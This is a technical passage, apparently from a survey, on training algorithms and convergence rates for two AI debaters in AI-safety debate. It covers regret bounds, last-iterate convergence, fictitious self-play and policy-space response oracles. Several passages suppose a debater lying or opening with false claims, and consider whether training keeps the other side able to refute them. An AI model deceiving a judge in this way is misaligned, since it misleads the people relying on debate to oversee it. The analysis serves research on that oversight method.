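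The logarithmic gap between Balanced FTRL's guarantee and the lower bound matters in debate because it grows in proportion to the debate's length. The guarantee contains the logarithm of the ratio of the number of actions in the tree to the permitted chance of failure, whereas the logarithm in the lower bound depends only on the chance of failure. In a debate of m statements with b options each, the logarithm of the tree's size is about m·log b. Fiegel and colleagues can remove the logarithm from one part of the bound by using a different penalty, Tsallis entropy, but it remains in the part that guarantees success with high probability, and each update becomes much slower to compute.

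Two newer algorithms suit debate's single verdict well, but neither lowers the number of episodes. In *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025) treat choosing a plan as choosing a route through a network. Their learner sees only its total loss after each game. With high probability, its regret is at most of order √(ZT log N), even against an opponent that adapts, where Z is the number of endpoints in the learner's own tree and N is again the number of plans. For Bob, Z is a million and log N is about 2,556, so this bound is far above the one for Balanced FTRL. Some gap is to be expected because this learner ignores the transcript, which Bob also has.

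*Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) modifies Balanced OMD for games with one loss at the end. It aims for a learner that does well even when the best strategy changes from time to time, as it would if Bob gave up lying and later returned to it. After each game, the algorithm mixes a little uniform random choice into the policy at the positions visited, so that no statement's probability there falls too low to recover. When the best strategy never changes, the expected regret is of order √(H·XA·T·log T).

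That bound still has a factor of H that is absent from the known lower bounds for a single verdict. It also covers only expected regret and assumes the opponent's behaviour in every game is fixed before training starts, whereas in self-play each debater reacts to the other.

Fiegel and colleagues left open whether a learner that starts without a map of the player's tree can avoid the extra factor of H. Both newer algorithms start with a complete map, so neither result answers the question.

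## When the final policies must themselves be near equilibrium

The guarantees for IXOMD, Balanced OMD and Balanced FTRL apply to the average of all the policies a debater held during training. Training a neural network yields only its latest policy, and Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, note that it isn't clear how to average neural network policies. Averaging the parameters doesn't work, because a network's output is not linear in them. For example, two networks can give identical answers even though their internal units are ordered differently, and a network with the average of their parameters may give different answers.

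One exact method is for the developer to save every version of the debater, pick one at random before each debate and use it until the verdict. This reproduces the sequence-form average because a version that rarely reaches a position rarely speaks there. However, the developer could have to store a hundred million versions after a hundred million debates.

### Kinds of convergence

Let g_t be the exploitability gap of the two policies in use at episode t. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, distinguish four goals:

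- Average-iterate convergence: the gap of the average policies goes to zero.
- Best-iterate convergence: the smallest of g_1, …, g_T goes to zero.
- Random-iterate convergence: the mean of g_1, …, g_T goes to zero, so a randomly chosen episode probably has good policies.
- Last-iterate convergence: g_t itself goes to zero.

Last-iterate convergence implies the other three. Liu and colleagues' result for trajectory Q-values was of the best-iterate kind.

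In the H-or-T game, usually called matching pennies, ordinary learning can drive the latest policies away from equilibrium. Suppose that after every round both players learn the expected payoff of each option and update with Hedge at a learning rate of 1. Alice, who wins when the picks match, starts with a 60% chance of picking H, and Bob starts with a 50% chance.

| Updates | Alice's chance of H | Bob's chance of H | Exploitability gap |
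|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 46% | 35% | 0.19 |
| 7 | 30% | 51% | 0.21 |
| 11 | 57% | 78% | 0.35 |
| 14 | 84% | 53% | 0.38 |

Bob moves towards T because Alice favours H, Alice follows him to T, he goes back to H, and each swing is wider than the last. But the average of the first fourteen pairs of policies is 49.6% for Alice and 54.6% for Bob, with a gap of only 0.05. A lower learning rate slows the spiral without reversing it. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the final policies fail to converge under both mirror descent and follow-the-regularized-leader, the two families behind the near-optimal algorithms for trees, and can cycle or become chaotic.

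### Bob's good play hides what Alice needs to know

*The Harder Path* proves that last-iterate convergence is slower in the worst case if learning is uncoupled and feedback is bandit. The proof uses a game with two options each, in which Alice's chance of losing is:

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays L | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Alice plays R | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The number ε is small and may be positive or negative. Bob's equilibrium strategy is to play L half the time whatever ε is, but Alice's depends on ε. She should play L 59% of the time if ε is 0.05 and 43% if it is −0.05. Any single policy for Alice leaves a gap of at least |ε|/2 in one of these two games, so she has to find out the sign of ε.

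Let Bob play L with probability 1/2 + δ. If Alice plays L, she loses with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta}{3}-2\delta\varepsilon.$$

Alice's chance of losing with R is 1/2 − δ/3, which doesn't depend on ε, so the sign of ε changes only her results with L, by 4δ|ε|. For ε = ±0.05, the difference is 0.1 if Bob always plays L (δ = 0.5), and Alice needs about a hundred games to detect it. At δ = 0.05 the difference is 0.01, and she needs about 10,000 games. At δ = 0 she loses half her games whichever sign ε has, so she can never learn the sign.

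Last-iterate convergence forces δ towards zero, because Bob's deviation alone creates a gap of at least |δ|/3 when ε is zero. The evidence Alice collects over T episodes is at most of order

$$\varepsilon^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\delta^t)^2.$$

Alice can determine the sign only once this reaches some constant. If Bob's gap δ shrinks like t^(−1/4), the sum grows like √T, and the smallest ε she can detect is of order T^(−1/4). This rate is the best compromise, because Alice learns more slowly if Bob converges faster, and Bob's own error dominates if he converges more slowly.

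The general theorem is stated for the p-th moment of the gap, E[g_t^p]^(1/p), which is the mean for p = 1 and the root mean square for p = 2. For p up to 2, no uncoupled learner can guarantee a rate better than t^(−1/(2+p)) on all these games. The limit is therefore t^(−1/3) for the mean and t^(−1/4) for the root mean square, and t^(−1/4) is also a limit for every larger p.

The choice of measure matters because occasional experiments raise the mean less than the root mean square. Suppose the players experiment with a reckless move, with a gap near 1, in a share q of episodes. This adds q to the mean but √q to the root mean square. In a million episodes, a mean of 0.01 allows about 10,000 such experiments, while a root mean square of 0.03 allows about 1,000.

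The theorem establishes the rate, but its constant is tiny. For p = 2 the bound is t^(−1/4)/236, which rules out a gap of 0.001 only for about the first 320 episodes. The bound is also for the worst case. According to Hait and colleagues, the algorithm of Ito and colleagues has a last-iterate rate of t^(−1/2) when the game has a unique pure equilibrium, though the constants can be arbitrarily large. Open debates have pure equilibria, but even the small tree has many, so it doesn't meet that condition.

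### From t^(−1/8) to t^(−1/4)

Cai and colleagues obtained the first rates for this setting in 2023, with methods based on mirror descent. The gap fell like t^(−1/8) with high probability and like t^(−1/6) in expectation.

Their 2025 method turns an average into a last iterate by playing it. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm internally but uses the running average of its strategies in the actual games. The internal algorithm needs to know how Alice's options would have done against Bob's latest internal strategy, which he never plays. Since payoffs are linear, she can work this out. If Ū^t lists the payoffs of her options against Bob's average after t stages, then the payoffs against his latest internal strategy are

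$$u^t=t\,\bar U^{t}-(t-1)\,\bar U^{t-1}.$$

With exact payoffs, the conversion requires no extra games, and the gap falls like 1/t, apart from a factor of the logarithm of the number of options. With bandit feedback, it requires many more games because the formula multiplies any estimation error by t. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the strategies fixed for about t⁴ games in stage t. By the end of that stage, the players have used about t⁵ games to reach a gap of order 1/t, so after T games in total the gap is of order T^(−1/5). The method still has to compute a running average, which is hard to do with neural networks.

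*The Harder Path* reaches t^(−1/4) in two ways, each with a drawback. In the first, both players use a shared random number to decide when to experiment and when to play their best current estimate. That estimate is the average policy of a standard bandit algorithm with implicit exploration, which they run on the experimental episodes. This method requires both the shared number and a new average at almost every episode.

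The second method avoids averages by adding a penalty of strength τ for straying from uniform play, which large self-play systems also do. The penalised game has a single equilibrium, and the learners approach it instead of circling. After t episodes they are within about 1/(τ√t) of it, and it lies within about τ of an equilibrium of the original game. The two errors balance when τ is of order t^(−1/4). But τ has to be fixed at the start, so the total number of episodes, T, must be known in advance. Before the end, the method guarantees only an error of order T^(1/4)/t^(1/2). In a run of 100 million episodes, that is 0.1 after the first million and 0.01 at the end, ignoring constants.

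Cai and colleagues object that guarantees for the final episode alone are too easy to get, since a learner can run any low-regret algorithm for T − 1 episodes and then play its average once. That objection has less force for neural networks, whose policies are hard to average. A developer also doesn't need the debaters to play well halfway through training. *The Harder Path* makes the same point about its first method, where the episodes of good play serve only to satisfy the definition. The t^(−1/4) limit applies to learners that must play near equilibrium throughout training, and may not apply when a trainer only wants a good final network.

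### The log-barrier method

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed both drawbacks in April 2026. Their learners share no random number, need no averages and don't have to know T. Suppose Alice plays option a^t and suffers a loss ℓ^t between 0 and 1. She forms an adjusted estimate for every option a:

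$$\hat\ell^t(a)=\frac{\ell^t\,\mathbf 1\{a=a^t\}-\tau^t}{\mu^t(a)}.$$

The first part is the usual importance-weighted loss. The second is a credit that every option receives, larger for rare options, so that none disappears. She then takes a mirror descent step:

$$\mu^{t+1}=\arg\min_\mu\Bigl\{\eta^t\sum_a\mu(a)\hat\ell^t(a)+\sum_a\Bigl[\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu^t(a)}-\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu^t(a)}-1\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

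The learning rate η^t shrinks like t^(−3/4), and τ^t like t^(−1/4) apart from a logarithm. The solution has a simple form in terms of reciprocals:

$$\frac{1}{\mu^{t+1}(a)}=\frac{1}{\mu^t(a)}+\eta^t\,\hat\ell^t(a)+\lambda,$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The log barrier keeps one unlucky game from doing much damage, because a single result changes any probability by at most a small fraction of itself. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, with the credit left out, and Alice plays an option that has a probability of 1% and loses. The estimated loss is 100, so the reciprocal of the probability goes from 100 to 110, and the probability falls from 1% to about 0.9%. Under Hedge with the same learning rate, she would multiply the probability by e^(−10), which leaves less than one in a million.

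The proof follows the adjusted losses instead of the policies. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, all of a player's options have the same expected adjusted loss. Let U measure how far these losses are from equal, by multiplying each option's difference by its probability, squaring the result, and summing over all options. If √U is at most τ, the exploitability gap is at most 2τK, where K is the total number of options of both players.

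Because the game is zero-sum, the effects that the players have on each other's losses cancel in the calculation of how U changes. Without the penalty, nothing would make U shrink, as in the spiral of matching pennies. The penalty removes a fraction of U at each step, proportional to η^tτ^t and so to 1/t, while noise in the estimates adds an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate:

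$$U^{t+1}\le\Bigl(1-\frac1t\Bigr)U^t+\frac{C}{t^{3/2}}+\text{noise that averages to zero}.$$

If U is c/√t, the first term reduces it by c/t^(3/2) per step, which offsets the added C/t^(3/2) and keeps U falling at this rate. So √U and the gap both fall like t^(−1/4). Earlier proofs tracked the distance to the penalised equilibrium, which moves whenever τ changes. This proof does not use that distance, so τ can decrease throughout training. A further argument controls the noise at all episodes at once.

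The method extends to trees by applying the same barrier to the sequence-form weights. If both players have perfect recall and use it, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policies at every episode t satisfy

$$\mathrm{gap}(\mu^t,\nu^t)\le 2K\tau\,\log\!\Bigl(\frac{t+T_0}{\delta}\Bigr)(t+T_0)^{-1/4},\qquad K=XA+YB.$$

Here τ and T₀ are settings that depend on K and δ. Fiegel and colleagues don't compute them, though they expect the constants to be reasonable in practice. Even apart from τ and T₀, the number of episodes grows with the fourth power of K. If we set τ to 1 and ignore the logarithm and T₀, reaching a gap of 0.1 in the small tree, where K is 30, takes (2 × 30/0.1)⁴, or about 1.3 × 10^11 debates. For six statements with ten options each, the same formula gives 2.4 × 10^29. These are upper limits, and nobody knows the best possible dependence on K for last-iterate convergence.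 Each update also changes the whole tree, so every debate in the larger example requires updating over a million numbers, compared with three information sets for Balanced OMD.

Even in matrix games, the proof implies that the number of episodes needed grows steeply with the size of the game. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, works out the missing constants for two players with d options each and gets a gap of order d²t^(−1/4) after t episodes, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of d⁸/ε⁴ episodes.

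Maiti, Zhang and colleagues had proved the t^(−1/4) rate for general convex sets of strategies in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (February 2026). However, their players observe the expected payoff of the two mixed strategies they chose. For debaters, that would be a long-run win rate, which takes many verdicts to estimate.

### Using the other debater's moves

The lower bound depends on Alice never seeing what Bob played. If she does see it in the game with the unknown ε, she can separately tally the games in which both played L. She loses about 62% of these if ε is 0.05 and 72% if it is −0.05. This difference stays the same however close Bob is to equilibrium, and he still plays L half the time.

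Hait and colleagues (May 2026) turn this into an algorithm for matrix games of any size. It runs in stages, each twice as long as the one before, and both policies stay fixed within a stage. At the end of a stage, each player estimates the payoff table from the results, adds a log-barrier penalty for both sides, and computes the equilibrium of the penalised game to play in the next stage. With high probability, the gap at every episode t is at most of order d²/√t, ignoring logarithmic factors. The policies change only about 27 times in a run of 100 million games.

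The difficulty is exploration. In a bandit problem, a learner can safely discard an option once it looks bad, but Hait and colleagues give a three-by-three game in which this fails. Whether both players should settle on their third option depends on a small payoff that appears only when one of them plays the second option and the other plays the third. Those combinations are very exploitable, but a learner that discards them early never learns of the small payoff. The log barrier keeps every option's probability above zero and lowers it as the option looks worse.

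They also ran the algorithm for 10 million rounds on two security games, in which a defender chooses patrols and attackers choose targets. The tables had 61 by 21 and 39 by 35 entries. The algorithm converged faster than five other methods, including the two t^(−1/4) algorithms of Fiegel and colleagues that they tested.

In September 2026 Zhang improved the rate to √(d/t), so about d/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound that holds for any learner on a bandit with d arms. The algorithm goes back to playing an average of internal strategies, as Cai and colleagues did, but gives less weight to an episode when the internal strategies differ a lot from the ones being played. This keeps the importance weights from getting too large. Each update takes time proportional to d.

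In a public debate, each side sees the other's statements. Even when debaters can't see each other's statements, a developer who trains both has the complete transcripts and can use them in the updates. An update rule that only reinforces each debater's own statements according to the verdict doesn't use this extra information.

But both theorems are for matrix games, where each player makes one choice and then sees the other's, and neither paper proves a version for trees. The theorems fit a debate in which both sides submit a single argument at the same time. In a longer debate, each option in the matrix is a complete plan, and a transcript shows only the part that came up. In the small tree, each debate visits two of the ten positions that Bob has to plan for. Even if Alice could see the whole plan, Bob has 1,024 plans, so d/ε² would be about 100,000 debates for ε = 0.1, compared with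 3,000 for the tree.

### Games that move between states

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the t^(−1/4) rate to Markov games, where both players see the current state and choose moves simultaneously. They then receive a payoff, and the game moves to a new state that depends on their moves and on chance. Later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. The learners don't see each other's moves, and they learn from one long sequence of play without restarts. The algorithm estimates each state's future value while updating the policies, and it relaxes its log-barrier penalty more slowly when those estimates lag behind.

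The number of rounds needed to reach a gap of ε falls from slightly more than 1/ε⁹ in the 2023 result to 1/ε⁴, with constants that depend on the game. A round here is a single move by each player, not a complete game.

The theorem assumes that play reaches every state from every other within some bounded expected time, whatever policies the players use. Debate violates this assumption even if a new debate starts as soon as the last one ends. If the states are transcripts and Alice never opens with R, play never reaches any position that follows R. So the theorem doesn't fill the gap between matrix games and trees.

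### What the rates mean in games

The next table converts the rates into numbers of games, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the game.

| Method | Rate | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average policies, or latest policies in matrix games with observed moves | t^(−1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Log barrier, opponent's moves unseen | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 | 10^8 |
| Playing the running average | t^(−1/5) | 100,000 | 10^10 |
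| Mirror descent result of 2023 | t^(−1/8) | 10^8 | 10^16 |

At five minutes per verdict, 10,000 debates would take one judge about five months of working time.

The constants can outweigh the improvement in the rate. For a debate with one simultaneous statement from each side and ten options per debater, the formula d/ε² gives 1,000 debates for a gap of 0.1. With the settings in Zhang's September paper and 98% confidence, the guarantee reaches that gap only after more than five billion debates. A developer who doesn't care how the debaters play during training could try each of the hundred pairs of statements about 1,840 times and solve the resulting table. That takes about 184,000 debates and gives the same guarantee for the final policies.

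## Fictitious play and neural fictitious self-play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player in every round plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Neural networks are hard to average after training, so neural fictitious self-play trains one network to learn the average policy by imitating its predecessors. The known convergence rates for fictitious play are measured in rounds. In a debate, one round could take millions of verdicts, because each debater has to learn its best response from games.

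### The first rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win pays 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. Alice and Bob both start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, so their choices match in every round. An option's score is the number of wins minus the number of losses it would have had against the opponent's choices so far. The best response is the option with the highest score.

| Round | Both play | Rock's score afterwards | Paper's | Scissors' |
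|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 |

They play scissors from round 5 to round 9, then rock for seven rounds, paper for nine and scissors for eleven. Wang (2025) gives the exact pattern in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, with each run two rounds longer than the one before. After j runs, j² rounds have passed and the top score is about 2j/3. The exploitability gap of the average strategies is the top score divided by the number of rounds, or about 2/(3√t) after t rounds. Reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 44 rounds, and reaching 0.01 takes about 4,400.

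The average strategies slowly spiral in toward the equilibrium, where each player chooses each option a third of the time. The players' actual choices never settle. In every round both players make a predictable choice, and either could win by switching.

This predictability makes fictitious play a bad way to play against an arbitrary opponent. If Bob knew Alice's rule, he could beat her every time, and her regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. When both players follow the rule, their total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap of their average strategies goes to zero.

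### Karlin's conjecture and its counterexamples

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, note that her proof, an induction that removes one option at a time, implies a gap of at most order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds, where one player has m options and the other has n. With ten options each, the exponent is −1/18, and reaching a gap of 0.1 could take 10^18 rounds, ignoring constants.

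Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2). Many related learning rules achieve that rate, and a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges faster, at a rate of 1/t.

Daskalakis and Pan disproved the conjecture for the case where an adversary breaks ties. They used the H-or-T game with n options, where Alice wins if the picks match. Her best response is the option Bob has picked most often, and his is the one she has picked least often. With three options, Alice repeats one while Bob picks the other two, until his three counts are equal. Both then play a slow two-option game on those other two, which adds to their total regret, until Alice's counts are also equal and the pattern can repeat. Nesting games this way gives a rate of t^(−1/n), but only if the adversary keeps choosing the unhelpful option among those tied.

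Fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate on the same game if ties are broken in a fixed order. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), by Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, proves this for all games where the payoff is nonzero only when both players pick the same option, even if some matches have larger payoffs than others. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), by Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, proves the same rate for larger versions of rock-paper-scissors, in which each option beats one neighbour and loses to the other. This second result holds for any way of breaking ties, provided both players start with the same strategy.

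These results left open whether the conjecture holds when ties play no part. Wang showed that it doesn't, using a game with ten options per player. No ties occur after the first round, yet the gap after t rounds shrinks only like t^(−1/3). The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, and play moves from one copy to the next. While the players are in one copy, the links change the scores in the other two and undo part of the earlier progress there. After k stages, about 36k³ rounds have passed and the top score is about 2k², so the gap is of order 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

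In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the rate can be as slow as any power of t. For every k from 2 upward, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player in which the rate is t^(−1/k). The game has 20 options per player for a rate of t^(−1/4) and 76 for t^(−1/8). The first move is prescribed, and after that each player always has exactly one best response. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in the proof language Lean.

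### How the construction slows play

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each cycle through the three options raises the top score by the same amount, but the cycles get longer, so the score rises more and more slowly and the gap shrinks. The gap stays large only in games where the players return to shorter cycles, which raise the score faster.

Abernethy and colleagues start from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which cycle q takes 9q + 18 rounds and raises the top score by 1. Leaving out a scaling factor, stage q of the larger game runs cycles q to 2q − 1, which takes about 13.5q² rounds and raises the top score by q. Extra options then keep the players from going on to cycle 2q by resetting the differences between the scores of rock, paper and scissors to their values at the start of cycle q + 1, without lowering the top score. The reset also takes on the order of q² rounds, so after Q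 stages the top score is of order Q² and the number of rounds, t, is of order Q³. The gap is the top score divided by t, so it is of order 1/Q, or t^(−1/3).

The payoff table never changes, so it must also determine when each reset happens. One of the extra options has payoffs that keep its score below the leader's until the last round of the stage, when it moves ahead. Both players pick it once, which makes the first reset option the best response. The first group of reset options lowers the scores of all the old options, and the second group raises them to the pattern needed for the next stage.

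The enlarged game can then replace rock-paper-scissors in another round of the construction. Going from t^(−1/k) to t^(−1/(k+1)) adds 2k + 3 options: one that ends the stage and two groups of k + 1 for the reset.

No single power of t is therefore guaranteed for all games. But the constants depend on the game, so the theorem doesn't determine how long any of these games takes to reach a gap of 0.1. The slowest known games without ties have an exponent of about 1/√n for n options, which is still far from the 1/(2n − 2) in Robinson's bound. Nobody knows which general properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate.

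### Faster variants

Optimistic fictitious play counts the opponent's latest choice twice, which can stop the players from overshooting. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that total regret stays below a constant in games where each player has two options and the only equilibrium uses all of them, so the gap falls like 1/t. Experiments in the paper suggest the same for games with 15 options. Having the players take turns updating instead doesn't help, since regret in matching pennies still grows at least like √t from almost every start.

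*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) has each player first work out how the opponent would respond to the player's current average strategy. The player then adds that response to the opponent's average and responds to the result, so each player computes two best responses per round. The paper proves that this converges at a rate of 1/t for cyclic games with three or four options, and for a family of games in which each option beats the one before it and the last is the best. For all other games, it proves only Robinson's bound.

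Fictitious play can also vary the weight it gives each new response, which is normally 1/t in round t. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) chooses the weight that makes the gap as small as possible, subject to a tiny minimum weight. Without that minimum, the method can get stuck. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, both players soon reach an average of one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses, and if both players break the tie by choosing paper, no positive weight reduces the gap.

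Markakis and Santorinaios prove a rate of 1/(κt), where κ is a game-dependent constant that they could not bound. In random games with up to 500 options per player, the gap fell roughly like n/t. For a game with 50 options, their method took about 4 seconds to reach a gap of 0.0001, compared with 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. But choosing the weight requires computing the gap, which two debaters who see only their own verdicts cannot do.

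### Fictitious play in a tree

Fictitious play applied directly to a debate would treat every complete plan as one option. Even the small tree of four statements has 32 plans for Alice and 1,024 for Bob, so Robinson's exponent would be 1/1,054. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, avoid listing the plans. They compute each best response by working backward through the tree, and they average policies in the sequence form, which weights each policy at a position by how often the player's own moves under that policy reach it. This is equivalent to fictitious play over complete plans, so Robinson's convergence proof still applies, but the work per round grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

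Averaging gives some protection against the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies once nobody is lying. If Alice opened with a false claim in one round out of a hundred, that claim is still in her average strategy, and Bob's best response has to refute it. This protection weakens as the average covers more rounds. A refutation that matters in 1% of debates adds at most 0.01 to Bob's payoff, so a response that only has to come within 0.02 of the best possible payoff can leave it out.

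In a public debate, each player could respond to the other's latest policy instead of an average of past policies. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that this converges when nothing is hidden. If each best response is correct at every position, the last statement is right after one round and the second-to-last after two, so six statements take six rounds. But a response learned from games is reliable only at positions that can arise against the opponent's policy, and the forgetting can start again.

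### Two networks and two memories

In most games the full tree is too large to traverse, so Heinrich and colleagues replace both steps with machine learning and call the result fictitious self-play. While Bob's average policy stays fixed, finding Alice's best response is a reinforcement-learning problem with one learner. Finding her average policy is a supervised-learning problem, in which a model learns to predict what her past policies would have done.

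Heinrich and Silver use neural networks for both. Each player has:

- a best-response network, which estimates how much each move would win and usually picks the highest;
- an average-policy network, which imitates the moves the player made when it was following its best-response network;
- a memory of recent games, from which the first network learns;
- a memory of the player's own best-response moves, from which the second network learns.

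The memory of games drops its oldest entries first, while the memory of moves uses reservoir sampling, which gives every past move the same chance of still being stored. The second network therefore learns an average over all of training. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent moves instead, learning diverged.

At the start of each game, each player follows its best-response network with probability η and its average-policy network otherwise. A player needs to play some games with its best-response network, because the average-policy network learns by imitating those moves, but if it played only those games, its opponent would learn to beat its latest response instead of its average. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1, so each player learns to respond to a mixture that is nine-tenths the opponent's average policy and one-tenth its latest response. This mildly anticipates changes in the opponent's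 average. When they set η to 0.5, progress stalled.

The advantage of neural fictitious self-play for debate is that it stores the average policy in a single network. That network learns by imitating a record of the debater's own statements, which requires no verdicts. In small poker games, the average policy came close to equilibrium.

### Which guarantee survives

Learned responses are never exact, so Robinson's theorem doesn't cover fictitious self-play. The relevant result comes from Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*. They study any process in which the strategies σ change according to

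$$\sigma_{n+1}\in(1-\alpha_{n+1})\,\sigma_n+\alpha_{n+1}\bigl(b_{\varepsilon_n}(\sigma_n)+M_{n+1}\bigr).$$

Here b_ε(σ) is the set of responses within ε of the best, α is the weight of the new response, and M is an error in the averaging. In two-player zero-sum games, the strategies converge to the set of equilibria if ε and α both shrink to zero, the α's add up to infinity, and the errors M cancel out over time. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

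Leslie and Collins also apply it to players who see only their own payoffs and may not know they are in a game. Each player estimates the value of its options and gradually shifts its strategy towards the better ones. Both the strategies in use and their averages then converge, but Leslie and Collins again give no rate of convergence.

Heinrich and colleagues' sampled version fits this framework if the learning improves enough from round to round. No theorem covers the neural version, because nothing ensures that the networks' errors shrink to zero.

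### What a round costs in debates

Take the debate of six public statements with ten options each, and let ε be 0.1. Against a fixed Bob, Alice could run an algorithm such as Balanced FTRL on her own. It would find a response within ε of the best after about XA/ε² debates, leaving out logarithms and powers of H. That is about 10 million debates for Alice and 100 million for Bob, or 1.1 × 10^8 for one round. By the same formula, two copies of Balanced FTRL playing each other would reach an ε-equilibrium in that many debates. If the debaters learn each best response from scratch, fictitious play multiplies the total by the number of rounds:

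| Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Debates in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 10 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| t^(−1/2) | 100 | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| t^(−1/3) | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^11 |
| t^(−1/4) | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^12 |

These totals leave out constants, and nobody has proved that debates follow any particular row. With Karlin's rate, the total grows like (XA + YB)/ε⁴, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many debates rather than four times as many.

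Starting from scratch is wasteful, though, because the opponent's average changes little between rounds. Heinrich and colleagues prove that if a response is within ε of the best in one round, it is within ε + α(1 − ε) in the next, for payoffs between 0 and 1. In round 100, where α is 0.01, the old response is at most 0.01 further from the best, and the debater only has to make up that difference. Old games also remain useful. In their poker experiments, each iteration added only a few new games and replayed 30 from a memory of 40,000.

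If every old debate stayed fully useful, the total might fall back towards 10^8. No theorem shows this, and Heinrich and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of learning per round guarantees convergence at all.

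## Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play responds to an unweighted average of everything the opponent has tried, so the opponent's early mistakes affect its play for a long time. Double oracle also collects best responses, but it weights them by solving the small game they form. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that plans a path while an adversary places sensors. Each row of their payoff table is a complete plan for the robot, and each column is a set of costs the adversary can impose. Fast algorithms find the best plan when the costs are known. An algorithm that finds a best response is called a best-response oracle, and double oracle uses one for each player to avoid filling in the whole table.

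Each player starts with one strategy. Every round then has three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which both players may use only the strategies collected so far.
2. Find each player's best response to that equilibrium among all the strategies in the full game.
3. Stop if neither player would gain. Otherwise, add the responses to the collections.

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose one of four arguments at the same time, and Alice's chances of winning are:

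| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Starting from A1 and B1, double oracle takes three rounds:

| Round | Collected strategies | Equilibrium of the small game | Best responses | Exploitability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1; B1 | A1 against B1 | A2; B2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | A1, A2; B1, B2 | A1 against B2 | A3; B2 again | 0.8 |
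| 3 | A1, A2, A3; B1, B2 | A2 and A3 equally; B1 and B2 equally | no gain for either | 0 |

In the last round Alice wins half the time. Switching to A4 would lower that to 45%, and if Bob switched to B3 or B4, she would win 55% or 60% of the time. The small game's equilibrium is therefore an equilibrium of the full game, although A4, B3 and B4 were never added to the small game. The gap stayed at 0.8 for two rounds and then fell to zero, so it could not be used to tell that the end was near.

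### Trained responses and sampled payoffs

In a long debate, nobody can compute an exact best response or look up a payoff. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that approximates both by playing games. As in fictitious self-play, any standard reinforcement-learning method can train Alice's network against Bob's fixed mixture. The new network then plays every network on the other side, and the trainer enters the average results in the payoff table. Alice's final strategy is a mixture of her saved networks, and she picks one at random from it before each debate.

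This partly protects against the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared. If Bob's newer networks can no longer refute a false claim, his collection still contains an older network that can. When Alice returns to the claim, the next equilibrium can assign that network positive probability again without retraining it.

### How many rounds

Every round before the last adds at least one new strategy, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of pure strategies. A pure strategy in a debate is a complete plan, so the limit is 32 + 1,024 = 1,056 rounds for the small tree and more than 10^101,010 for six statements with ten options each.

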